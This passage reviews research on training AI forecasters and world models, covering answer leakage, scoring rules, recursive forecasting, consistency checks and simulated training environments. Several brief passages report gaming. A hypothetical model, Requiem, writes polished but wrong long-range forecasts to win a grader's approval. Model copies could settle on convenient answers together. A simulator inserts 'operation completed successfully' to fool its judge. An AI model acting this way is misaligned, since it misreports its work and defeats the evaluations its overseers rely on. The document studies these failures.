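In a test on past events, the answer is usually somewhere online. A search limited by date can still reveal it, because publishers edit articles after the publication date and later events can affect which pages a search engine ranks first. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly snapshots of the news and gave the forecaster only articles from at least a month before the answer was known. Afifi and colleagues allowed live searches but blocked prediction-market sites, removed later material and had another model check each remaining result for hints of the answer.

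Researchers can detect such leaks by reading what the forecaster retrieved and counting the pages that reveal the answer. They can then calculate how much the leaks could have changed the results. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models to predict current market prices from news summaries. A later check found the price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of 1,024 summaries, four of them in the main experiment. Because Levy had capped the penalty on each question, those four could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with observed gaps of 0.2 to 0.3.

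The strongest check is to repeat the test on live questions, whose answers are not yet known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review based on Metaculus's own analyses, casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched the best humans, because those claims were based on past questions. One of these claims, based on 177 questions, did not replicate on a different set.

The model may also remember the answer from its original training. Developers don't always publish a cutoff date. Chandak and colleagues could find none for the Qwen3 models, so they tested only on events after the models' release in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues also used Qwen3, but their test questions start in February 2025, so they can't completely rule out this kind of leak. Before its forecasting training, the model scored close to 0.25, so it probably remembered very little. Telling a model to ignore what it knows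 doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend they didn't know the answers.

A third kind of leak occurs when a language model writes questions from the article that contains the answer. In the OpenForecaster project, more than 40% of the selected questions included the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for these giveaways. After Chandak and colleagues removed the giveaways, training improved the forecaster.

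A text search finds obvious leaks of the answer but misses hints in the choice of question. For example, asking who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July implies that somebody will. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by writing questions only from earlier news. Another check is to have a model forecast from the question alone. In the AlphaBet test, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.801 without any articles, slightly worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, so the wording revealed little about the answers.

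A leaderboard can also overstate skill when participants can see market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this result because it sells human forecasts, but the check is sound, and anyone can run the same model with and without the price. In the tests by Afifi and colleagues, hiding the price worsened the frontier models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect they measured.

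Accuracy alone is not a proper score, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the forecaster was 51% or 99% sure. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the model's probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

Prizes for rank give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when the score on each question is proper. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and only the top scorer gets a prize. If nine report 0.7 and the tenth reports 1, the tenth has a 70% chance of winning outright. One can detect this problem by checking whether the honest report has the highest expected payoff.

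Luck also inflates the top of a large leaderboard. A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that one of many AI entries will eventually pass the human score by chance. In Dominus's analysis, 90 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the market price. If so, about two would look significantly better by luck, which matches the number that did. Comparing index figures from different dates is also misleading, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months for this reason, although their forecasts hadn't changed.

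### How far training can go

Optimists expect more training of this kind to produce a forecaster far better than any human. A model can read much more than a person, and each day's news supplies new questions. In the OpenForecaster project, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving as the number of training questions grew. AI systems have also closed a 20-point gap with the Metaculus professionals in about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated parity for November 2026, and the institute reported that parity was likely in July.

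The main objection is that outcomes are a noisy training signal. Levy tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for coming close to the correct answer. Another was rewarded for coming close to a random draw based on that answer. If the correct answer was 60, the draw was 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first model was right about 75% of the time. The second was right about 65% of the time, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. When Levy trained models on real events, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

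Levy has since added that these experiments used the faulty division by the standard deviation, which weakens the result. The later projects also show that training on outcomes can work with a few thousand questions. But because outcomes are noisy, removing small errors takes many more. Suppose the true chance is 60%. Showing at two standard errors that a forecast of 0.6 is better than one of 0.7 takes about 380 resolved questions. If the rival forecast is 0.65, it takes about 1,500, and if it is 0.61, about 38,000. Each halving of the error requires four times as many questions, so progress from good to superhuman could be much slower than from bad to good.

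One response is to grade the reasoning instead of the outcome. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts at 30 questions and found that forecasts with detectable errors in their reasoning were right about as often as those without. They therefore trained a forecaster on another model's grades for its research and reasoning. It scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where lower is better, which beat the larger models they tested but not the human reference of 0.134. The grades are available immediately and are less noisy than outcomes, but the forecaster learns what the grader considers good reasoning, which may differ from what predicts events.

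The supply of questions is another limit. Chandak and colleagues kept only 7% of the 745,000 questions their system wrote, and the news covers some subjects far more than others. Old questions also lose their value when their answers are in a new model's training data. Some uncertainty will remain however well a forecaster reasons. In Dominus's data, the score for market prices improved from 0.0843 when the benchmark's questions were chosen to 0.0767 ten days later, because traders had learned things that may not have been knowable earlier. Chandak and colleagues say the limit of predictability is still unknown.

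The evidence suggests that training can improve forecasters further, especially on subjects without an active market. It doesn't yet show that training can take a forecaster far beyond the best humans, since no entry on ForecastBench has clearly beaten the market price. If a student's chance of passing differs by two percentage points between two versions of the tutor, forecast errors of that size can reverse the versions' ranking unless the errors are the same for both. By the calculation above, removing a two-point error would require exam results from nearly 10,000 former students.

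## Forecasting outcomes too distant to train on

A forecaster meant to replace slow feedback still has to be trained on that feedback. A university can train one on former students only if their exam results are already in. If it introduces a new kind of tutor, it has to wait a year for the first relevant result. To learn how tutoring affects careers ten years later, it has to wait ten years or find records from ten years ago, when there were no AI tutors.

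Testing a forecasting method involves the same delay. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the ideal experiments would take at least ten years each, so its author looked for old forecasts to check instead.

### Inability and lack of incentive

A long-range forecast can be bad because the available information barely helps predict the outcome. Even a forecaster who uses that information perfectly should expect some logarithmic penalty, as with the Brier score, and *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) uses this remaining penalty to define how much any method could gain. Suppose 70% of students pass next year's test, and the best possible reading of a tutoring conversation sorts them into two equal groups with pass rates of 75% and 65%. A forecaster with this reading would have an expected penalty only about 1% lower than that of someone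 who forecast 70% for every student. Catt suggests estimating this possible gain at each horizon (the time between forecast and outcome) before choosing a method.

A model may also be able to forecast the outcome but have learned to do something else. Arun's post *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes an imaginary model called Requiem. It makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead, but its three-month forecasts are polished, persuasive and wrong. During training, its developers could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month. For longer ones, they rewarded whatever another model judged to be a good answer at the time, so Requiem learned to make those forecasts impressive rather than accurate.

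Intermediate questions can help tell these problems apart. Requiem's long forecasts went wrong even on near-term developments that it should have been able to predict. Similarly, a forecaster might explain a student's likely failure next year by saying the student will stop attending within a month, yet give that only a 2% chance when asked directly. The forecaster then isn't using what it knows in its long-range answer, and a better reward might help, though no reward will help if the information isn't there.

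### Hoping that short-range skill transfers

The simplest approach is to train a forecaster on questions that resolve quickly, then use it on distant ones. This assumes that its skill and effort carry over. The forecaster can usually see the resolution date in the question, so it could learn to treat distant questions differently, as Requiem did.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared two models trained for this task with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. Higher scores are better:

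| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained 30B model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained 30B model beat GLM-5.3 by 7.5 points on short horizons but trailed it by 5.1 on long ones. Because GLM-5.3 is a different model, these scores don't show how much training helped at each horizon. But choosing between the two by their short-horizon scores would have meant picking the worse forecaster for long-horizon questions.

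*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a similar reversal in a simulated world, where 28 models forecast quantities such as population and territory. More capable models tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal could be slight. It's also unclear how closely the simulated world resembles the real one.

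The evidence on human forecasters covers much longer periods. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They argue that predictability tends to decline with time, but at different rates for different subjects. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not on every subject. A transfer test on one kind of question may therefore be weak evidence about another.

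A large tournament on existential risk was designed partly to test whether forecasters' short-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, all of them short-term. These results can show whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views about the distant future than less accurate ones, but not whether those views are right.

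### Backtesting over long periods

Backtesting can also cover distant outcomes, for example by giving a model only information from 2016 and asking it about 2026. This assumes that the model has no information about what happened in between, and that the past resembles the future.

But a modern model's original training covers most or all of those ten years. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) describes a way to measure how much this affects financial forecasts. It uses models with a separate version for each year, trained only on data up to that year. Researchers can make the same historical forecast with an earlier and a later version while keeping the inputs and procedure fixed, so any change in the forecast comes from the later training. The models work directly on numbers, which makes the comparison easier than it would be for a language model, whose prompts and search results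 also affect its answer.

A language model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid the leak, but it would have far less text to learn from. Developers also have few independent long periods to use for training. Twenty years of records contain only two ten-year periods that don't overlap, and a single pandemic or recession can affect thousands of outcomes at once.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

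Some errors are visible before anything resolves. If a forecaster gives both major US parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into automatic tests. Three of them are:

- Negation: the probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1.
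- Consequence: if P implies Q, then P can't be more probable than Q.
- Conditional probability: the chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, must equal the chance of both.

For example, if a forecaster gives a student an 80% chance of passing next year's test and a 90% chance of graduating if they pass, the chance of doing both must be 72%. If the forecaster says 60%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

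Paleka and colleagues measured the size of a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. With probabilities p for an event and q for its negation, this profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p + q = 1 and about 0.01 when p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. The researchers used 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. The researchers had asked each question separately, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other.

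They then compared these violations with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the conditional-probability rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, meaning that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The negation check was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the two sets of questions. Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models do better on both. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together.

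The checks apply equally well to distant questions, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on events that resolve in 2028. Chandak and colleagues ran these on their OpenForecaster model and found that training on outcomes had reduced the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts by 15%, although consistency on negation got worse. This suggests that some benefit of the training carries over to distant questions, but it doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

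A forecaster that always gives 50% passes the negation check perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably on others, and accuracy didn't reliably improve. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the checks without forecasting better. Models may also have little room to improve on the easiest checks, because *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already did very well on two simple ones.

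In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made a model's forecasts both more accurate and more consistent. For each question, they generated related questions and collected a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities and reasoning on all of them. They then trained a smaller model to revise the whole set of forecasts. The training penalty combined the Brier score on the original questions, consistency violations, and distance from the original forecasts. On new questions, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations fell by 82% to 90%.

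Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from something other than consistency. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, while averaging ten separate runs of the original forecaster improved it by 6.6%. When the smaller model was given the probabilities without the reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%. The method also needs resolved questions for its Brier term, so it can't replace real outcomes, though it may make better use of those available.

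### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody can observe the outcome in time, developers can reward a forecaster for agreeing with other forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and give its best estimate, each person can expect to score best by doing the same.

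But forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also agree without doing the work. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They can win by all saying 500 million after serious modelling, or by all saying zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always works hard can rule out the second solution, provided the others know such a person is taking part and expect careful researchers to reach the same answer.

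Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the other team will miss. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices on 30 June. Some competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and others for prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. The two groups' median errors were almost equal, at −0.53 and −0.52 on a standardized scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for people with no reward for accuracy. The group rewarded on real outcomes did somewhat better on a measure that covered the full range of each forecast.

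Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. But the experiment tested it on forecasts less than a month ahead, with a reference panel that had already forecast earlier outcomes well. Teams of copies of one AI model would be a harder case, because the copies share blind spots. Each can also easily predict what the others will say, so they could settle on a convenient answer without communicating.

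**Self-resolving markets** use a later forecast in place of the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast then determines the payments, except that the last few participants receive a flat fee. If the final probability is r, a forecaster who moved the market from a to b receives

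r log(b/a) + (1 − r) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Moving the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4.

This formula rewards people for predicting the final forecast, so they have reason to report truthfully only if that forecast is a good substitute for the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues assume a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence, all participants hold the same beliefs about the outcome and about what evidence might turn up, and they know this. Under this assumption, they can disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Without it, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 but expects more optimistic participants to move the final forecast to 0.85 does best by reporting 0.85. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that participants in these markets need a common prior for truthful reporting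 to be their best strategy.

A participant might also exaggerate to push later forecasters towards a more confident answer, since confident agreement pays more. The design counters this by placing enough people with independent evidence between each paid participant and the end of the sequence. Copies of one model that read the same articles would not have independent evidence.

There is little practical evidence for paying traders in an ordinary prediction market according to its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers paid traders according to final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show how they would trade if they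 knew that only the final price mattered.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun's proposal is for models like Requiem, which could make good long-range forecasts but care mainly about rewards they will receive soon. It divides a distant forecast into short steps. At each step, the model predicts its own next forecast, and only the last forecast is about the event itself. Arun's example is an election three months away. For a student who will take the tutor's one-year test next September, the chain could have three links:

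| Date | What the forecaster predicts | What determines its score |
|---|---|---|
| September | The forecast it will make in January | The January forecast |
| January | The forecast it will make in May | The May forecast |
| May | Whether the student will pass | The test result the following September |

The forecaster now waits four months for each reward instead of twelve, and honest forecasting should still be its best strategy. In May, a proper scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best one. In January, the penalty is the squared distance from the May forecast, so the best forecast is the average of those it might make in May. For example, if the student has an even chance of passing an exam in March, and the May forecast will be 0.8 if the student passes and 0.4 if not, the best January forecast is 0.6. This is also the honest probability that the student will pass the final test.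 The same argument applies to the September forecast.

The forecaster might expect its later self to make a mistake and try to predict it. Arun replies that the later self would have a reason to avoid any mistake the earlier one could foresee. This assumes that the later self is at least as good at spotting the mistake. The developers would explain the scheme and this argument to the model, because its incentives depend on knowing how they will score it.

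The real test result is essential because, without it, the forecaster could predict 0.9 for every student at every date and get a perfect score, since its forecasts would all agree with each other.

### Temporal-difference learning

The chain closely resembles temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates an estimate of future reward using the next estimate. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

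Here V(s) is the estimate in the current situation s, and s′ is the next situation. The reward received between them is r, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the student example, r is 0 until the test and γ is 1. If the January estimate is 0.6, the May estimate is 0.8 and α is 0.1, the update moves the January estimate to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.62. In the last update, the test result replaces the next estimate.

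In plain TD learning, information about real results moves back one link at a time. With one intake of students a year, the first test results would correct the May forecasts. Better May forecasts would improve the January forecasts in the second year, and those would improve the September forecasts in the third. A single model that makes all three forecasts might generalize sooner, but plain TD learning is still a slow way to teach a forecaster something it doesn't know. Arun instead aims to get the model's best answer before any training. If the model already knows how to forecast, explaining the chain to it might be enough.

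### How a small bias builds up

Suppose a student's chance of passing is 0.50 throughout the year, but the forecaster adds 0.03 to every forecast and expects its later forecasts to have the same bias. Its May forecast is 0.53. In January it predicts that May forecast and adds 0.03, giving 0.56. In the September before that, it predicts the January forecast and adds 0.03, giving 0.59. With twelve monthly links, the same bias would raise the earliest forecast to 0.86. Shorter links therefore bring faster rewards but let more bias accumulate.

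Arun models such a preference as a bonus proportional to the forecast p, which we can write as bp. If the model expects the next forecast to be m, it chooses p to maximize −(p − m)² + bp. The best choice is p = m + b/2, so b = 0.06 adds 0.03 at every link. Arun notes that with a logarithmic score, the bias would grow exponentially instead of linearly. Other errors count only once. For example, if the forecaster misjudges the test in May, earlier forecasts contain the same error but don't add to it.

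Training can remove the accumulated bias because each link produces a visible error. On average, the September forecast is 0.03 above the January one, which is 0.03 above the May one. Training on these two differences would bring all three forecasts down to 0.53. The forecasts would then agree with one another, so the remaining error of 0.03 would appear only when students take the test. Removing that last error also takes more data. If forecasts typically change by 0.2 between dates, about 180 students are enough to detect an average error of 0.03 at two standard errors. The link from the May forecast to the test needs about 1,100 students, because pass-or-fail results vary by about 0.5. How quickly training works depends on how strong the bias is and how efficiently the model learns.

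### Conditions and evidence

According to Arun, the method works only if the developers can obtain a trustworthy final result and keep control of the rewards until it arrives. The forecast must not substantially change the result, as it might if teachers gave extra help to students with low forecasts. The model must also believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it suspects that it is in a test with no real reward at the end, it may go back to writing answers that look good. A record of keeping such commitments would help. Rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well as rewarding all of them.

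The method also depends on the model's goal. It gives a reward-seeking model a reason to be accurate, but does nothing for one whose goal is simply to please the person asking. Arun also warns against using these forecasts as a reward for training another system, which is how a developer would want to use the tutor's forecaster.

Arun reports no experiment, and nobody else appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from Levy's small models, which learned from market prices on 512 unresolved questions. The smallest model's average penalty fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a model can learn from another forecast without waiting for the outcome. But Levy calculated the penalty against the same kind of market prices, so it measures agreement with traders, not accuracy about events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says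 that training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias, because the forecaster learns the market's mistakes. Levy's prices also came from traders with money at stake, whereas the model in Arun's chain learns from its own forecasts.

A small, inexpensive experiment could test directly whether a chain of forecasts recovers accuracy that a direct question fails to elicit. Researchers could reward a model for accuracy only on questions that resolve within a week, and have another model judge its longer forecasts immediately, as in Requiem's training. They could then compare the first model's direct four-week forecasts with its first forecasts from chains of four weekly links. The outcomes would be known within a month.

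## Simulating what an action leads to

A chain of forecasts shortens the wait for each reward, but it still estimates only the probability of one distant event. A world model predicts the events leading up to it. For the tutor, it would take a student's current situation and a possible reply, and predict what happens to the student each week until the exam.

### How a simulated run becomes a reward

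Besides the world model, the developer needs an evaluator, which scores the final state. The procedure is:

1. The policy proposes a reply to a student.
2. The world model predicts the student's situation a week later.
3. The policy acts again in that predicted situation, the world model predicts another week, and so on.
4. After the last week, the evaluator judges whether the student would pass the exam.
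5. The developer repeats the whole run several times and uses the average score as the reward for the original reply.

If 14 of 20 simulated runs end in a pass after one reply and 11 of 20 do after another, the first reply gets a reward of 0.70 and the second gets 0.55.

Existing world models for language-model agents mostly cover much shorter periods. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state as text, such as the webpage after a click or the output of a command. Some predict the full state and others only what changed. Predicting only the changes suits webpages because they can run to thousands of words, while a typical click alters only a few elements. In compact text games, models that predict the full state get about 99% of single steps right.

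Even 99% accuracy per step may not be enough for a long run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, about 40% of fifty-step runs would go wrong.

### Language models as training environments

Developers often train agents (policies that use software over many steps) in working copies of that software, which take a lot of engineering to build. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) replaces these copies with a language model. In its method, Simia-RL, OpenAI's o4-mini receives a description of the available tools, one example of a completed task and a record of what the agent has done so far. It writes the output or error message that the agent's latest action would produce. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether the task succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

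The researchers trained a small model on office tasks that use one application, then tested it in the real environment on tasks that use two or three. Before training, it completed 57.8% of the two-application tasks and 27.3% of the three-application tasks. Training in the real environment raised these figures to 60.8% and 28.6%, and training in the simulated one raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

The lead over real training is small. Judging by the percentages, the tests had about 51 and 55 tasks, so the lead is two or three tasks in each. The researchers think the simulation helped because its error messages were more informative. The real software gave a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini's messages might give the reason, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. If they are right, the simulation was more useful for training partly because it did not copy the real software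 as accurately.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained specifically as a simulator. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines and Android phones. The simulator takes the history and the agent's next action, reasons about the action's effect, and then writes the environment's response.

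To measure the simulator's fidelity, the team compared 2,170 predictions with real responses. A judge model scored each prediction for factual accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The larger version of the simulator scored 58.71 out of 100, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Its base model scored 54.74 without simulator training. Search engines were the hardest to simulate, with a best score of 37.82, because their results depend on a huge number of changing facts.

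The team then trained agents in simulated environments and tested them on benchmarks outside the simulator.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon (tasks across many applications) | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (multi-step tool use) | 21.5 | 33.8 |
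| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. When the team used Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the simulator, the agent improved little or not at all, scoring 66.7 on Claw-Eval and 47.8 on QwenClawBench. The gains on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark also depended on giving the simulator detailed instructions, which described each environment's hidden state and specified when to inject errors or hold back results. Without them, the agent reached only 24.6 on MCPMark, and its Tool Decathlon score fell to 31.5.

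For WideSearch, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of invented facts. The simulator wrote search results that hinted at an answer without giving it in full, so the agent had to open the pages. It learned to open about 4 pages per task, while an agent trained with a live search engine dropped to about 1.5. On real searches, the agent trained in the fictional worlds scored 50.3 and the other scored 45.6.

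So the largest gain came in the area where the simulator was least accurate. This makes sense if the purpose is to practise a skill, because an agent can learn to read pages carefully even if every fact on them is false. The database also supplied the correct answers, so the reward didn't depend on the simulator predicting them. A tutor's reward would depend on the world model predicting which reply leads to a better exam result, because no database holds that answer.

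### Drift away from the real world

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how accuracy declines in long simulations, where a world model builds on its own earlier predictions. Ordinary language models passed 96.1% of checks on the state of the simulated environment in the first five steps and 89.4% after step 25. For masked diffusion models, which don't have to write text from left to right, the rate fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. Agents trained on the diffusion models' simulated runs still improved by up to 47 percentage points, so a simulation can still be useful after a moderate loss of accuracy.

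Drift can get worse as the policy trains, because its new behaviour may lead to states that the simulator was not trained on. Suppose the tutor's world model was trained on human tutors who explained each step. If the policy starts to give a new kind of hint, the world model has to predict how students will respond without any data on such hints. If the prediction is too favourable, training will make the policy give that hint more often.

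These errors can be hard to notice. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a model that accepted an action the real environment didn't support, then kept later events consistent with it. The agent could reach its goal in a situation that could never have arisen. A consistency check would miss this error because the simulated events don't contradict each other. Replaying the actions in the real environment is a better test, where one is available. In two text environments, agents succeeded more often inside simulators made by prompting alone, but substantially fewer of their action sequences worked when the researchers replayed them in the real environment.

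Training can also introduce errors into a simulator. The Qwen team rewarded its simulator partly with scores from a judge model, and the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its score without improving the prediction. The team then added strict checks against known results and told the judge which content had to match exactly. Without such safeguards, an evaluator could easily mistake an inserted phrase for evidence that the agent had succeeded.

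### Whether a simulated run adds any evidence

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who only needs to choose between actions can often skip the simulation. The paper studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. Because a single run can take hours, an agent can save time by having a language model simulate how two programs would train, then running only the predicted winner. The paper's alternative, a World Reward Model, learns from past runs to predict the winner without simulating the training.

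Let X be everything known before either program runs: the task, a report on the data and the two programs. Let η₁ and η₂ be the probabilities, given X, that each program wins. A simulator produces its imagined run from X and perhaps some random numbers. Once X is fixed, the imagined run therefore contains no further information about the real result. If the simulator leads the agent to choose program 1 with probability π₁ and program 2 with probability π₂, the chance of choosing the winner is

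π₁η₁ + π₂η₂ ≤ max(η₁, η₂).

Suppose the information in X gives program 1 a 70% chance of winning. If program 1 wins in 80% of the simulator's runs and the agent follows a single run, it will choose the winner with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Always choosing program 1 would raise this to 0.70. More simulated runs can bring the agent closer to 0.70 but never above it. To do better, the agent needs new evidence, for instance from training each program on a small part of the data.

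Similarly, for the tutor, simulating a student's year a thousand times reveals nothing about that student beyond what the conversation and the world model's training already contain. Even if all the runs agree, they are one model's prediction rather than a thousand observations.

However, the theorem compares the best possible decision rules, which no real model follows. The product of 37 and 48 contains no information beyond the two numbers, but most people have to work it out in steps. Similarly, a language model may make a better choice after reasoning about what would happen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only experiments can settle which method gets closer to the limit.

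### Fitting the whole log

A world model can also mislead an agent if it is trained for the wrong kind of accuracy. A program's log may contain hundreds of lines about progress and only one with the final score. A world model trained to predict the whole log will mostly learn to predict progress messages.

Lee and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries. Every entry is 0 or 1.

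| | Better program | Worse program |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance that an irrelevant entry is 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Single rate fitted to the whole log | 0.16 | 0.85 |

In this example, the world model can use only one rate per program for all eleven entries. The best fit is the average of the entries' rates, which is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the better program and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the worse one. The model therefore predicts success more often for the worse program and selects it every time. If the same model were fitted to the success entry alone, it would select the better program.

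The model in this example makes its mistake because it is restricted to one rate, and a model that could fit each entry separately would avoid it. Modern language models are far more flexible, but their capacity is still limited, and the example shows how training uses that capacity. Lee and colleagues also mention an earlier web agent that succeeded less often when it predicted the whole next page than when it made no prediction. For the tutor, a world model trained on complete student records could become very good at predicting logins and message lengths while learning little about exams.

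### ForeCritic

Lee and colleagues built a World Reward Model called ForeCritic by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges were right 53% to 62% of the time. ForeCritic's probabilities were also well calibrated. It gave a probability above 0.9 on 38% of the pairs and was right on 95% of those.

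Many test pairs included a program that ForeCritic had seen in training, paired with a different one. On 501 pairs where both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%. All 26 tasks also appeared in its training. In a small test on programs from another source, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgements and a general-purpose model in 63.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

ForeCritic had trained on thousands of real results and the general-purpose judges hadn't, so comparing them doesn't show that direct prediction beats simulation. Before that training, the same model was right only 54.5% of the time, so most of its advantage comes from the real results. A fairer test would compare ForeCritic with a world model trained on the logs of the same programs. The researchers say they would have liked to compare the approaches on more equal terms.

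They also put ForeCritic inside three existing agents and tested each on ten tasks. It cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, for example from 3,711 to 497 seconds. Average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals for two agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for the third. With another fast model in its place, which was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents' average scores fell, in one case from 0.616 to 0.484. The average scores are only a rough guide, because each agent had one scored run per task and lower scores were better on three of the ten tasks.

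A training reward also needs to reflect how much each action scores, not only which one is likely to score higher. Suppose one action always scores 0.6, while another has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 and otherwise scores 0. The second action wins 51% of the time, but its average score is only 0.31. A policy rewarded for its chance of winning would learn to choose the second action. A developer can avoid this by training the model to predict the score, which the theory covers but ForeCritic doesn't do.

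### Worlds with several actors

Office software mostly changes only when the agent acts, but a student's year depends on teachers, friends and other courses as well as the tutor. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models simulate situations like this. It uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. A program that applies the rules can calculate the actual result of any set of orders.

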